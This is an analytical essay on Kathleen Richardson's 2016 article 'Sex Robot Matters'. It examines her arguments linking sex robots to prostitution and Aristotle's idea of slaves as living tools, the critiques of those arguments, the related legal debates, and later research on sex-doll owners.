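# Kathleen Richardson's "Sex Robot Matters: Slavery, the Prostituted, and the Rights of Machines"

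## The article, its origin and its use

*Sex Robot Matters: Slavery, the Prostituted, and the Rights of Machines* is an article by the anthropologist Kathleen Richardson. It appeared on 2 June 2016 in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* (volume 35, issue 2, pages 46 to 53), a quarterly from the engineers' association IEEE. The magazine reposted the article on its website on 29 June 2017.

Richardson argues that the makers and promoters of sex robots model an owner's relationship with the machine on the buying of sex, in which a man treats the seller as a thing. Slavery also treats a person as a thing, by making them property, and Richardson thinks that this old idea "is driving robotics today". She argues that proposals to give robots rights extend the idea and could diminish what it means to be human.

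### Richardson, Levy and the campaign

Richardson spent years studying roboticists before she campaigned against some of them. According to CSaP's *Professor Kathleen Richardson*, a profile from a Cambridge science policy centre, she took a doctorate in social anthropology in Cambridge, did fieldwork in the robot laboratories of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and then studied robots as therapy for autistic children. When the article came out, she was Senior Research Fellow in the Ethics of Robotics at De Montfort University in Leicester, where she is now a professor. Her training explains much of her argument. Anthropologists of technology ask which ideas about gender, class and race people build into the things they make. Richardson agrees that a sex robot is a machine, but she is concerned with the human relationship that its builders copy, so the reply that it is only a machine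 does little to answer her.

In September 2015 Richardson and Erik Billing, a researcher at the University of Skövde in Sweden, launched the Campaign Against Sex Robots. Most people will have heard of it as a call for a ban, as in the headlines of De Montfort University's *DMU expert calls for ban on robots that can be used for sex* (2015) and ITPro's *Campaign calls for ban of AI sex robots*. According to the university's notice, Richardson had the milder aim of raising awareness and persuading developers to rethink what they are doing. Neither the campaign's founding paper nor the 2016 article proposes a law against sex robots. But critics responded first to the idea of a ban. Kate Devlin, a computer scientist at Goldsmiths, University of London, shared the worry about sexism and objectification but called a ban "shortsighted", according to Goldsmiths' *Campaign to ban sex robot research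 is "shortsighted"*.

The campaign had a model in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Richardson cites in the founding paper when asking whether roboticists should respond to sex robots in a similar way. In the abstract of a 2016 talk, *Are Sex Robots as Bad as Killer Robots?*, Richardson quotes an Oxford academic who had signed an open letter against autonomous weapons but would not have signed one against sex robots. Richardson responds by asking how far men's dominance of robotics and AI shapes which technologies the field regards as an ethical problem.

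Both the campaign and the article respond mainly to *Love and Sex with Robots* (2007) by David Levy, a British chess master who turned to writing about artificial intelligence. Levy forecasts that people will form intimate attachments to robots and routinely have sex with them. Döring (2017), in *Vom Internetsex zum Robotersex*, lists the book among predictions that sex with advanced robots will be normal for people of all genders by 2050.

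Richardson criticized the comparison Levy uses to make this plausible. In the book, Levy draws parallels between paying a prostitute and buying a sex robot, and reasons that people who buy or rent robots can expect about as much satisfaction as prostitutes' clients get. Levy even gives the robot an advantage, because a manufacturer can program it to express affection convincingly, whereas a prostitute has to feign affection and may have little enthusiasm for doing so. Levy also suggests that robots could reduce prostitution. Richardson stresses, in 2015 and again in 2016, that the parallel between sex robots and prostitution comes from Levy and other advocates, not from her.

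By then Levy's subject had its own conference, with a second meeting planned for Malaysia in November 2015. Richardson cited the conference as a sign that sex robots were entering mainstream robotics. The Malaysian authorities cancelled the meeting shortly after the campaign began, though it is hard to show that the campaign contributed.

*The Asymmetrical 'Relationship'*, Richardson's founding text, is four pages long and usually called the 2015 position paper. Richardson argues that only the buyer counts as a subject in prostitution. Because the buyer is free to ignore what the seller thinks and feels, she argues, the exchange works by switching off empathy, and robots built on that pattern will reinforce it. The paper ends by proposing a campaign. Richardson mentions slavery only in passing, when citing the computer scientist Joanna Bryson's view that robots are mere appliances. She also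 remarks briefly that people who campaign for robot rights do not always campaign for the rights of all humans.

In the 2016 article those two asides become half the argument. Richardson keeps the core of the position paper, including a quotation from a man who buys sex ("It's like renting a girlfriend or wife"). She adds Aristotle's account of the slave as a living tool, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as the standard to judge by, and a case against machine rights aimed at the philosopher David Gunkel and the legal scholar Kate Darling. She also favours prostitution laws that punish buyers and not sellers.

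The 2015 position paper relied on the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen for its account of empathy and of why men show less of it. The article does not cite him. It repeats the claim that buying sex disrupts empathy, but refers the reader to Richardson's own earlier work for support. The article is longer than the position paper and makes a broader argument, but gives less support for its psychological claims.

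### The machines, then and now

Richardson defines a sex robot as "a doll with programs and motors", which people mostly imagine or make in the form of a woman or girl. She concedes that "in reality there are really no sex robots". Makers could put some software into a doll and call it a sex robot, but she considers the result closer to automata, the clockwork figures of earlier centuries.

Richardson names three makers. RealDoll, the American brand of the artist Matt McMullen, sold life-sized figures with silicone skin over a jointed PVC and steel skeleton, and McMullen was starting to add voice-activated programs. The photographs on the article's first page are RealDoll's, used with the company's permission. The engineer Douglas Hines was developing Roxxxy at the American company TrueCompanion, which according to ITPro had planned to launch it in 2015. The Japanese company Trottla made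 sex dolls that resembled girls of about five.

The concession weakens Richardson's argument less than one might expect, because she says her concern comes from the ideas and practices people draw on to make and promote these objects, rather than from the technology itself. This protects the article from the complaint that it attacks machines nobody could buy. Because there were hardly any owners of sex robots to study in 2016, the evidence had to come from advocates' writing and from human prostitution.

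Ten years later, her definition still fits the products on sale, though the software has changed far more than the bodies. RealDoll's next-generation dolls have heads that talk, blink and turn, and are expected to cost $21,000 to $24,000. Twelve owners were testing them in October, according to SEXTECHGUIDE's *RealDoll's New AI Sex Robots Have Memory and Boundaries* (2026). The Chinese maker WMDoll charges much less for its dolls, $1,500 to $2,000, but more for conversation, which runs on large language models and costs another $100 to $200 a month. If the owner stops paying, the doll loses its memory of what the owner has told it, the journalist 余 reports in *中国AI情趣娃娃，成了全球抢手货* (2026).

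Movement is far less advanced. SEXTECHGUIDE's *Evas Doll Gives Its Sex Dolls Voice-Controlled Robot Legs* (2026) describes legs on two models that lift and spread on command while the doll is plugged in. The company is still working on walking. Male versions exist, but mostly as plain dolls. SEXTECHGUIDE's *RealDoll's Logan* (2026) reports that RealDoll's new male figure costs $6,999 and cannot talk or connect to anything.

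Richardson's last paragraph places sex robots within a wider effort to build machines as companions, and the industry has moved in the direction she described. Realbotix, which owns RealDoll, also makes general-purpose humanoids and advertises them as a remedy for loneliness. Hawking (2026), in *Your Child's Next Teacher Could Be a Sex Robot*, reports that a school district in New York State is paying the company $57,590 for a humanoid to use in classrooms.

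### What followed from the article

The largest claims for the article's influence come from Richardson's employer, De Montfort University, in *The Ethics of Sex Robots and Harms to Women and Girls*. This is an impact case study for the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, through which the UK's funding bodies grade university research and use the grades to allocate funding. Universities write these case studies to earn a high grade, so they have a strong incentive to emphasize their research's influence.

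In it, the university calls the article "the first ethical framework against sex robots", rooted in attachment studies and abolitionist feminism. The description is right about abolitionist feminism. Abolitionist feminists regard prostitution as a form of sexual inequality that the law should help to end by targeting buyers. The article defends this position and cites writers who hold it, including Andrea Dworkin and Melissa Farley.

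The attachment half of the framework is harder to find in the text. Attachment studies deal with the bonds people form, especially between children and their caregivers, and what happens when those bonds fail. None of the article's 63 references is to such research, and the word "attachments" occurs only once, in a description of what Levy believes. The university credits the attachment side to three other works by Richardson, but two date from 2018 and one from 2019. The research behind them may have been under way in 2016, since her project on robots and autism began in 2014. But the published article has at most a hint of the attachment side, in the closing claim that people experience their own humanity only with other people. The university seems to have read Richardson's later framework back into the article.

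The university also states that the article has been among the 20 most viewed in the magazine's catalogue, but gives no number of views and no date for the ranking. The only large figure in the case study, over 440,000 page views by December 2020, is for the 2015 position paper. The university includes the 2016 article in its list of peer-reviewed outputs but leaves out the position paper, which is the one critics usually criticize.

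The article does not appear in the part of the case study on effects outside universities. The university credits the campaign with coverage on the BBC, Fox News, Channel 4 and Netflix, and with putting sex robots on the agenda of women's organisations in Britain, France, the United States and Australia. It also credits the campaign's profile for events in Houston, Texas, where a group called Elijah Rising petitioned to keep "robot brothels" out of the city, using arguments that Richardson had prepared. The petition drew over 13,000 supporters, and the university counts the campaign against the city's "sex doll brothel" as a success.

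Richardson's part in American legislation was more direct. Daniel Donovan, a Republican congressman from New York, drafted the CREEPER Act of 2017 against child sex dolls and robots and asked her for written evidence. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but the Senate did not. Another Republican, Vern Buchanan of Florida, introduced a new version in September 2020, and that Congress ended the following January without enacting it. The university lists the bill as an impact on regulation even though it had not become law. The case study's summary also mentions regulations in the UK, but its details cover only the United States. The bill's link to the article is slight, since the article has only two sentences on child dolls and the bill did not cover robots in adult form.

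Both scholars and policy writers have cited the article. *Our Sexual Future with Robots* (2017), a consultation report from the Foundation for Responsible Robotics, cites it for its reading of the myth of Pygmalion, the sculptor who fell in love with his own statue. The myth is usually read as a love story, but Richardson reads it as a story about a one-sided relationship, and the report presents her reading without disputing it. Other writers cite the article for its call to abolish sex robots and place Levy at the opposite end of the range of views.

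Richardson's claim concerns where the idea of a sex robot comes from. She insists that slaves were never tools and that robots are not persons, and she expressly declines to treat today's robots as counterparts of Aristotle's slaves. Some critics reduce her argument to the claim that sex with robots equals slavery and prostitution, which is not quite what she wrote. Her campaign against sex robots tends to get more attention than these distinctions. In *Should society accept sex robots?*, a hostile account, Hancock (2020) describes the campaign as the world's largest organised resistance to the production of sex robots and accuses Richardson and other feminists of using abolitionist narratives to get the machines criminalised.

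Richardson has since renamed the group the Campaign Against Porn Robots, and in 2025 she published a book, *Sex Robots: The End of Love*. The idea of people as property, which she took from Aristotle in 2016, has become the book's general theme. In *The Politics of Love*, on her website, she calls it "property relations" and describes it as the desire to turn everything into property.

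## Prostitution as the model for sex robots

Richardson does not number her premises, but her argument about prostitution runs roughly as follows:

1. The people who promote sex robots model the owner's relationship with the robot on paying for sex.
2. A man who pays for sex treats the seller as an object and disregards what she thinks and feels, which is unethical.
3. If a practice is unethical between humans, extending it into machines is unethical too.
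4. So developing sex robots on this model is unethical.

The third premise closely follows Richardson's statement that if the practices behind sex robots are wrong between humans, "they are not ethical for extending into machines".

*Should we campaign against sex robots?*, a book chapter by the legal scholar Danaher and the ethicists Earp and Sandberg, is the best-known critique of the argument. They reconstruct the argument of the 2015 position paper in much the same way, but with one more step, the conclusion that we ought to campaign against sex robots. Their first objection concerns that step. A campaign could do anything from demanding a total ban to asking manufacturers to think about ethics, and a ban needs far stronger reasons than a request. They found signs of both aims in the campaign's materials and in Richardson's remarks to the press. They suspect, though they call this speculation,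 that the campaign won attention with the extreme position and retreated to the modest one when challenged.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to the 2016 article, because Richardson doesn't call for a ban or a campaign there. The other two objections need more attention: that she describes sex work one-sidedly, and that the analogy with robots is weak.

### Levy, Loebner and Pygmalion

Richardson has good evidence for the first premise, at least where Levy is concerned. Besides Levy's book, she cites "Robot prostitutes as alternatives to human sex workers", a paper he wrote with Hugh Loebner. Loebner funded the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots that try to pass as human, and spoke openly about paying for sex. He said he paid for food, clothing and shelter, so why not for sex? Richardson quotes this to show that at least one prominent patron of humanlike machines counted sex with a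 woman as an ordinary purchase.

Levy answered her in person two weeks after the article came out, in a debate reported in Everything Zoomer's *Would You Have Sex with a Robot?* (2016). He said he discusses prostitution to show that people will have sex with robots for the same reasons they pay for sex. This is a forecast of demand, which someone who disapproves of prostitution could also make. Danaher (2014), in *Sex Work, Technological Unemployment and the Basic Income Guarantee*, lists the four reasons Levy relies on: clients want to believe the feeling is mutual, want variety, want sex without complications, or have little success finding partners.

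Prostitution is also only half of Levy's case. According to a summary on the website of the IEET, a technology think tank, Levy begins with studies of why people have sex, in which the top reasons are pleasure and emotional connection. He turns to prostitution later to explain why somebody might choose a robot over a human partner.

So the premise is too strong to describe everything Levy says. But Levy does more than forecast. In the debate he remarked that many sexual encounters involve no empathy or affection, and asked, "So why not do it with robots?" Richardson accuses him of taking the least reciprocal kind of sex as good enough to copy, and this remark comes close to doing that.

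Her other evidence is the myth of Pygmalion, as Ovid tells it in the *Metamorphoses*. Richardson writes that Pygmalion had grown tired of the local prostitutes, and in a later interview she calls him a "sex-buyer". But Ovid's Pygmalion is repelled by the prostitutes of his city and lives alone, and nothing in the poem suggests he was a customer. The rest of her reading is better supported. Pygmalion makes a woman to replace the real ones he disapproves of, and when the statue comes to life she blushes but never speaks. The story does show a man preferring a woman with no history or wishes of her own, but it is poor evidence that this preference comes from prostitution.

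### What buyers think of sellers

Richardson supports the second premise with two remarks by men who pay for sex. The remarks come from *Men Who Buy Sex* (2009), for which Melissa Farley, Julie Bindel and Jacqueline Golding interviewed 103 men in London. One is the comparison with renting a girlfriend. In the other, a man says that you pay for the convenience, "a bit like going to a public loo". Both are ugly and show that some buyers think this way, but two remarks cannot show how many do. Farley and Bindel are also prominent campaigners against prostitution.

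In 2015 Richardson quoted a third man, whom she left out in 2016, who said, "I feel sorry for these girls but this is what I want". He has noticed how the women feel and goes ahead anyway. If empathy just means noticing feelings, he has some. But Richardson's position paper defined it as recognising another person's feelings, taking them into account and responding to them, and by that definition he lacks it. The article also omits this definition, so it is harder to tell what she means there when she says that buying sex disrupts empathy.

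Richardson also tells the story of Brenda Myers-Powell, who entered prostitution in Chicago at 14 to support her two children and her grandmother. Myers-Powell cried throughout her first paid encounter, and the buyer carried on. Richardson, who gives no reference for the testimony, asks whether such encounters are the exception or the rule in the sex trade. That is the right question, but one case can't answer it, and this case involves a child. Defenders of sex work condemn what the buyer did as firmly as abolitionists do.

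The second objection from Danaher and colleagues carries over in full to the 2016 article. They cite a research review by the sociologist Teela Sanders and others, who report that a minority of clients commit violence, that regular clients and sex workers often treat each other with respect, and that many clients are looking for intimacy. Danaher and colleagues add that plenty of unpaid sex is selfish or unequal, so anyone who condemns paid sex in particular has to show what payment adds. They also point out that people routinely ignore the feelings of the massage therapists and carpenters they hire, yet nobody proposes abolishing massage or carpentry for that reason.

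Hancock, who once worked with the campaign and accepted the comparison between sex workers and sex robots, makes a similar criticism. At the time, Hancock was studying women who sold sex outdoors, often to survive, and still thinks their clients lacked empathy. Research on indoor sex work, including with women who worked through an agency, changed Hancock's mind about the comparison. Many of these workers spent much of their time listening, advising and keeping clients company, and some who worked by webcam never met a client in person. Hancock concludes that the comparison relies on a view of prostitution as violent and oppressive, which is accurate for only part of the trade.

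Hancock mentions two papers by Richardson on the supposed similarities, but the reference list contains the 2015 paper and a 2017 conference talk, not the 2016 article. The criticism still applies to the article, since Richardson makes the same claim about buyers there. Hancock's sample is also limited, because the essay deals only with the part of the trade that uses the internet. While Richardson generalises from the worst cases, Hancock draws largely on some of the better ones.

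Hancock argued in 2020 that no existing AI could give the relationship advice and coaching that sex workers provide. That argument is now out of date, since language models routinely hold such conversations, including inside some of the dolls on sale. But Hancock aimed it at Levy as much as at Richardson, because both compare robots with a version of sex work that leaves out most of the talking.

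Richardson gives the abolitionist reply to this in *What the idea of “sex robots” tells us about prostitution*, an interview with the British campaign group Nordic Model Now. She says men know that if they want sex with a woman, they have to take account of what she is thinking and feeling. They go to prostituted people so that they don't have to, and she says that otherwise "there'd be no prostitution". On this view, a polite regular client differs from a brutal one only in manners, because both have paid to avoid considering whether the woman wants them. Richardson calls this paid rape. In the article, she also says that talk of "agency" ignores the power and inequality surrounding the choice to sell sex, and that no money can compensate a person for giving over their body to another.

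This is a much stronger position than the one the quotations support. If paying for sex is objectifying by definition, surveys of clients can't refute the second premise, and the remark about the public loo can't support it. The remaining disagreement is about consent, and more data about clients would not settle it. Hancock and Danaher and colleagues think that an adult can genuinely agree to sex for money, as people agree to other work they would not do unpaid. Richardson thinks that sex is different and that clients pay because the other person does not desire it.

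Hancock also complains that critics of sex robots ignore male dolls. Richardson answers in the interview that men are not sexually objectified, because there is no mass market in their bodies, and says that over 99% of buyers are male. In the 2016 article the figure was 80%. She does not explain the difference, though men are the large majority either way.

### Prostitution law and the trafficking figures

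The dispute about consent extends to the law. Richardson supports laws that criminalise only the buyer, which she calls the Nordic model, because they target the people with the most power and help sellers leave prostitution. She opposes the approach of Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand, which she describes as decriminalisation, and says it has made prostitution and sex trafficking more common.

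Danaher and colleagues oppose prohibiting sex work. They argue that a ban might help a woman who is being forced to sell sex, but a woman who sells sex because she is short of money loses the option she judged least bad. They add that criminalisation makes it harder for sex workers to report violence. The Nordic model reduces this reporting problem, since a seller who goes to the police is not confessing to a crime. But a law that drives away buyers still takes away her income, which is why the model's supporters put so much weight on helping women leave prostitution.

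Richardson's statistics on trafficking need correcting. She opens the article by saying that sexual exploitation makes up 79% of identified human trafficking and forced labour 18%. She cites the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's 2012 global report, but these figures come from its 2009 report. The 2012 report gives 58% for sexual exploitation and 36% for forced labour, and by the 2024 edition forced labour had the larger share. All these figures cover only cases that authorities detected, so they partly reflect what the police were looking for. The error does not affect the argument about robots, but it makes prostitution look like a larger part of trafficking than it is in the report she cites.

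For evidence on the effects of legal prostitution, Richardson cites a 2013 study in *World Development* by the economists Seo-Young Cho, Axel Dreher and Eric Neumayer. They reasoned that legal prostitution could increase trafficking by enlarging the market, or reduce it if clients switched to sellers who work legally. Comparing up to 150 countries, they found that those with legal prostitution had larger reported inflows of trafficked people on average, which suggests that the effect of a larger market outweighs that of clients switching to legal sellers.

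That supports Richardson, though less firmly than she implies. The main analysis compares countries at one time, so it cannot show that trafficking rose after a country changed its law. The measure covers all kinds of trafficking and depends on reports, which some countries collect much better than others. Cho, Dreher and Neumayer also warn that their result is not enough to justify a ban, since legal status may improve conditions for people who work legally.

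### Taking the person out

Even if Richardson is right about prostitution, her argument needs the third premise to show that copying it in a machine is wrong, and that premise looks false as a general rule. Until the mid-2000s, camel owners in the Gulf states used small boys as jockeys, many of them trafficked from South Asia and Sudan. After Qatar and the United Arab Emirates banned child jockeys, the owners replaced them with small remote-controlled robots strapped to the camels. Using the robots is fine, even though the practice that inspired them was appalling, because that practice was wrong for what it did to the boys, who are no longer involved.

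Levy could say the same about sex robots. Richardson admits that at first sight they seem preferable to the violence that women in prostitution regularly experience. In the interview with Nordic Model Now, she even says she would "celebrate and support" sex robots if she thought they would help. So she does not believe that sex with a machine is wrong in itself. She answers that sex robots harm even women who never encounter one, because of what men learn to expect from women.

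This answer separates the two cases. Spectators didn't watch camel races for the pleasure of dominating a child, so robots could replace the child jockeys without preserving anything objectionable. A sex robot looks like a woman because its owner wants something like a woman, and on Richardson's account he wants one whose feelings he can ignore. The third premise should therefore be narrowed to the claim that extending a practice to machines is wrong when the practice was wrong partly because of an attitude to people, and the machine sustains that attitude.

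Richardson's opponents often compare sex robots to vibrators. According to the IEET, Levy argues that if it is permissible to use a vibrator, it is permissible to use a sex robot. Richardson replies that a vibrator isn't a copy of a person, and that its true equivalent for men is a sleeve-shaped toy. Her argument is stronger, because her whole objection is to the robot's human form.

The third objection from Danaher and colleagues is that Richardson hasn't shown that the attitude carries over from the machine to women. In the position paper she pointed out that prostitution had grown alongside internet pornography and sex toys, with the share of men who reported ever having paid for sex rising from 5.6% in 1990 to 8.8% in 2000. This counts against Levy's hope that substitutes reduce demand, but many other things changed in that decade, and the figures don't measure how men treated women.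 Danaher and colleagues note that studies of pornography and sexual violence conflict, and they expect research on robots to be just as hard to interpret. Their objection applies even more strongly to the 2016 article, where Richardson drops these figures and argues instead that automation in general has not reduced inequality, which is a separate question from whether the attitude carries over.

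Richardson may still be right that robots won't reduce prostitution. Danaher gives two reasons that don't involve empathy. First, most people would rather have sex with a human; in a 2013 poll, only 9% of respondents said they would have sex with a robot. Second, people who lose other jobs to automation may turn to selling sex.

Interviewed for the podcast episode *Sex Robots* (Bartneck, 2019), the philosopher Robert Sparrow points out that anyone who claims robots could reduce rape by giving men an outlet has already accepted that acting out a fantasy changes behaviour. They must then consider that it might make the behaviour more attractive. The point is also awkward for Richardson, who is confident that dolls won't make men treat women better and nearly as confident that they will make things worse, but has little direct evidence for either claim.

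Sparrow's own argument does not depend on predicting later behaviour. Most people would be disturbed to learn that a former partner had built a robot that looked like them and was acting out raping it, even if they were sure that nothing further would happen, because of the attitude this expresses towards them. In the same episode of Bartneck's podcast, Levy makes a large concession by agreeing that mistreating a humanlike robot is wrong, since it signals to other people that such treatment is acceptable. That leaves Levy and Richardson disagreeing mainly about whether ordinary sex with a robot that cannot refuse is already a form of mistreatment.

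Manufacturers could change what a sex robot expresses, if that is the problem. Danaher and colleagues discuss Roxxxy, whose makers advertised a personality called "Frigid Farah" that shows reluctance when the user touches it. They suggest that regulators could forbid such settings and require every robot to signal consent. Danaher's *Building better sex robots* develops the idea by drawing on feminist pornography, whose makers responded to bad pornography by producing their own. Danaher wants more varied bodies, less crude scripts, and more women involved in the design. He concedes that feminist pornography has stayed a niche product.

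Richardson's argument implies that redesigning sex robots would do little to meet her objection. A robot that consents on cue still does what its owner paid for, and a robot that sometimes refuses does so because a customer or a regulator chose the setting. In both cases, the owner never has to deal with another person's wishes. This seems right, but it is just as true of masturbation, which she doesn't object to. She therefore also needs the claim that rehearsing sex with a humanlike figure changes how men treat women, and that is a question about the men who own the robots.

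### Studies of owners

Researchers had hardly studied owners when Richardson wrote. Bartneck noted in 2019 that the conference on love and sex with robots had not yet published any empirical study of people having sex with one. Hancock relied on Kate Devlin's book *Turned On* (2018), which describes communities of doll owners who are tender towards their dolls and show no sign of violence. Owners willing to talk to a researcher may not be typical, and kindness to a doll is weak evidence of how its owner treats women.

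Craig Harper, Rebecca Lievesley and Katie Wanless made a more direct comparison in the *Journal of Sex Research* in 2023. They surveyed 158 people who owned sex dolls and 135 who did not, and found no substantial differences in most of the psychological traits they measured. The owners scored lower on inclination to sexual aggression, which is evidence against the most alarming predictions. However, they were more likely to see women as unknowable, which is close to what Richardson would expect. Because the survey was done only once, it cannot show whether owning a doll encourages that belief or whether men who already hold it are more likely to buy one. To find out, researchers would have to question people before they buy a doll and again some years later. They would also have to study talking robots separately, because a machine that answers back and remembers its owner might affect him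 differently from a silent doll.

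## Slavery and the person as a tool

The men in these surveys own their dolls, and the other half of Richardson's argument is about ownership. She thinks the idea that a person can be property is much older than robotics, and finds its clearest statement in Aristotle, who defended slavery in the fourth century BC.

### Aristotle's living tools

The passages come from the first book of Aristotle's *Politics* (1253b to 1254a), where he discusses how to run a household. He says a household needs tools, some living and some lifeless. For the pilot of a ship, the rudder is a lifeless tool and the lookout is a living one. Richardson's version reads "a ship's rudder uses a lifeless rudder", which makes the example unclear. Aristotle calls property a collection of tools for living, and a slave a living piece of property that can take charge of other tools.

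In a passage that writers on robotics like, Aristotle imagines every tool doing its work on command or seeing for itself what needed doing. He compares such tools to the legendary statues of Daedalus and the tripods of Hephaestus, which walked into the gods' assembly by themselves. If shuttles could weave and plectrums could play the lyre unaided, he argues, craftsmen would need no servants and masters would need no slaves.

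Aristotle says that the slave belongs entirely to the master, as a part belongs to a whole, whereas the master is only the slave's master. Anyone who by nature belongs to another in this way, "in spite of being a man", is by nature a slave. Aristotle therefore counts slaves as human, but later in the same book he denies that they can deliberate about what to do. Richardson quotes this denial when she compares the slave with the woman whom a buyer treats as an object. She leaves out his next remark, that a woman can deliberate but her deliberation lacks authority, although it would have suited her argument better.

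People quote Aristotle's passage about the loom because it sounds like a description of automation, though he wrote it more than two thousand years ago. Richardson mentions the philosopher Rafael Capurro, who concludes from it that if lifeless things came alive, there would be no need for slaves. The Stanford Humanities Center's *did greeks believe their robots* goes further, arguing that self-moving tools would make free labour unnecessary too, and that Aristotle could conceive of an end to slavery only under those conditions.

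*Slave as an Automaton in Aristotle* reads the passage as a justification of slavery, in which somebody has to be a slave because looms do not weave by themselves. This seems the better reading, because Aristotle is explaining why a household needs slaves, not making a prediction. An engineer who quotes the loom as a hopeful prophecy is therefore quoting from a defence of slavery, even if unknowingly. Bradley notes that modern classicists have often treated the "living tool" as crude ideology for an economy that depended on slave labour.

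### The argument from resistance

Richardson replies that slaves were never tools of any kind, because a tool does not resist its user and slaves did, most famously in the uprising Spartacus led against the Roman Republic. Their owners got work out of them by force. On this view, Aristotle described a relation of power between two people as if it were one between a person and an instrument. Birhane and van Dijk (2020) make much the same point in a section heading of *Robot Rights?*, "Slaves are Humans Abused as Machines".

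The argument is valid, but Aristotle could reply that Spartacus was never a natural slave. Aristotle distinguishes natural slaves from people who are slaves only by law, such as prisoners of war, and according to the historian Appian, Spartacus had been a soldier before he was captured and sold. Nobody can apply this distinction, however. As Christiaens points out, Aristotle admits that physical marks do not reliably separate natural slaves from free people, so an owner could never know that he was entitled to his slaves.

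Other passages in the *Politics*, which Richardson doesn't use, would support her better. Aristotle says that Sparta's serfs, the helots, were always lying in wait for the city's misfortunes. He recommends farming with slaves who lack spirit and do not all come from the same people, so that they will not revolt. He also advises masters to offer slaves freedom as a reward, which would make no sense if they were only tools. Richardson does quote Aristotle's unnamed opponents, who held that slavery rests on force and is therefore unjust. But she then attributes the idea that slavery is based on coercion to Aristotle himself, who was trying to answer it.

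Richardson argues from both resistance and coercion that slaves were not tools, and the argument from coercion is more convincing. Most slaves never joined a revolt, but a slave who was too frightened to resist was no more a tool than Spartacus was. Slaveholders needed threats because they were controlling people. Richardson also remarks that Aristotle wanted slaves to embrace their subjugation, but a slave who really did so would still be a person, despite not resisting.

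In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales considers AI servants that are roughly as sophisticated as humans but have no desires unrelated to their service. They would have no reason to rebel, so their obedience would not show whether they were mere tools. Refusal is also poor evidence, since a robot can be programmed to show reluctance, as Roxxxy was. Richardson therefore needs her later claim that every human being has a subjectivity that things, robots and AI lack. Slave revolts support the part of that claim about humans but give no evidence about machines.

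### The words "machine" and "robot"

Richardson also uses etymology to show that slaves and machines have separate origins. Following an online etymological dictionary, she traces "machine" to a Greek word for a contrivance, something artificial. The word didn't come to mean a device with moving parts that applies mechanical power until the seventeenth century.

The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.* (*Rossum's Universal Robots*), a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. The robots in it are workers assembled from biological parts on a production line. Other artists turned them into machines later in the 1920s. Richardson concludes that workers inspired robots more directly than any mechanical device did.

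Richardson is right about the play but omits the most relevant fact about the word "robot", its origin in forced labour. Loh and Loh, in *Social Robotics and the Good Life*, trace it to the Czech *robota*, which can mean forced labour. *Beyond the Command* (2021), citing the Oxford English Dictionary, reports an earlier English use of "robot", dating from 1839, for a central European system of serfdom in which tenants paid their rent in labour. Serfdom is not slavery in Aristotle's sense, because the landlord did not own the tenant outright. Still, the word meant forced labour before anyone applied it to a machine, and Richardson could have used this history to connect servitude to robotics much more directly than she does through Athens.

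The plot of Čapek's play also supports Richardson's argument, because the robots rise up and kill almost everyone, so by her own test they were not tools. But I would not put much weight on etymology, either for or against her argument, because few engineers who say "robot" are thinking of serfs.

### Is Aristotle "driving robotics today"?

Richardson's largest claim is that Aristotle's view of persons as property "is driving robotics today" and enables researchers to argue for robot rights. As evidence, she lists four works and says that writers on AI and robotics regularly cite the passage about tools. Two of the works are by the philosophers Capurro and Mark Coeckelbergh, and another is by Gregory Hampton, who teaches literature, so their citations are weak evidence about the people who design robots.

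Authors can also quote a passage without being influenced by it. Richardson quotes Aristotle at length and rejects him. Hampton's book is a warning. In a sentence that *Beyond the Command* reproduces, Hampton writes that robots "are becoming the new slaves of the future" and expects this to harm society. Other authors may add a famous quotation to a conclusion they reached on other grounds.

*The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) illustrates the kind of evidence a claim of influence needs by tracing citations and authors' own accounts of how they came to the subject. For example, it finds that an early article by Gunkel (2006) referred to little previous writing on the moral standing of artificial beings outside science fiction. A similar study of roboticists would look for references to Aristotle in their lectures, interviews and design documents, and examine whether reading him had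 changed anything they built. Richardson was well placed to look for this evidence because she had done fieldwork in robot laboratories, but her article doesn't report any roboticist there mentioning Aristotle.

It is easier to defend the weaker claim that engineers might repeat an old pattern of mastery without having learned it from Aristotle. *Beyond the Command* argues that designing subservient machines "unwittingly invokes oppressive social relations", including slavery and colonialism. Hampton told Eric Molinsky, who hosts the podcast *Imaginary Worlds*, that images of slavery guide many engineers of humanoid robots without their knowing it. He has American slavery in mind, and robot stories from the United States remind him of *Uncle Tom's Cabin* and Nat Turner's rebellion. American slavery is a more plausible source than a Greek treatise, though an influence that nobody notices is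 hard to confirm.

Some lawyers deliberately borrow from ancient slavery, mostly from Roman law. Andrew Katz and Ugo Pagallo draw on the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman master let a slave manage, which allowed the slave to do business without being a legal person. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) describes their proposals and responds that long-discarded slave laws are not the strongest case for a new legal structure. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that Roman slaves were both human beings and property, and that the legal system began to strain as they took on more business, because nobody could sue them. These lawyers want to know who pays when a machine's deal goes wrong, so their interest in Rome does not show that ideas about slavery lead anyone to build robots.

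### Bryson's "Robots Should Be Slaves"

Joanna Bryson is Richardson's main example of a modern writer who repeats Aristotle. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), Bryson argues that people should build, sell and legally treat robots as slaves, not companions. By "slaves" she means "servants you own", not people you own. She makes four claims: having servants is good, provided no one is dehumanised; a robot can be a servant without being a person; it is right for people to own robots; and it would be wrong to let people think their robots are persons. She adds that it would also be wrong to build a robot that we owed personhood to.

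The chapter draws on Bryson's work on a humanoid robot in the 1990s. The robot didn't work at all, yet colleagues kept telling her that it would be unethical to unplug it. People have limited time and attention for relationships, and Bryson worries that they may give machines some of what they would otherwise give other people. Institutions can also use a machine to escape blame. If an army says that its robot made the decision, the commanders are no longer held responsible, which Bryson compares to blaming the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison on a few "bad apples" among the privates. She also gives the everyday example of an unstaffed railway station where the early train fails to stop and nobody is there to find you a taxi to the airport.

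She therefore places the duties on builders. They should back up a robot's memory and make its body replaceable, so that nobody would hesitate to save a human instead of a robot from a fire. They should also avoid a human shape where they can. A company that followed this advice could hardly make a sex robot of the kind Richardson describes.

Bryson anticipates Richardson's conclusion when she writes that in humanising robots we "further dehumanise real people". Six years later, Richardson writes that giving machines rights could reduce the idea of what it means to be human. Neither explains very well how this happens. Wasted attention and misplaced blame are real harms, but a person can suffer both without anyone thinking of them as less human.

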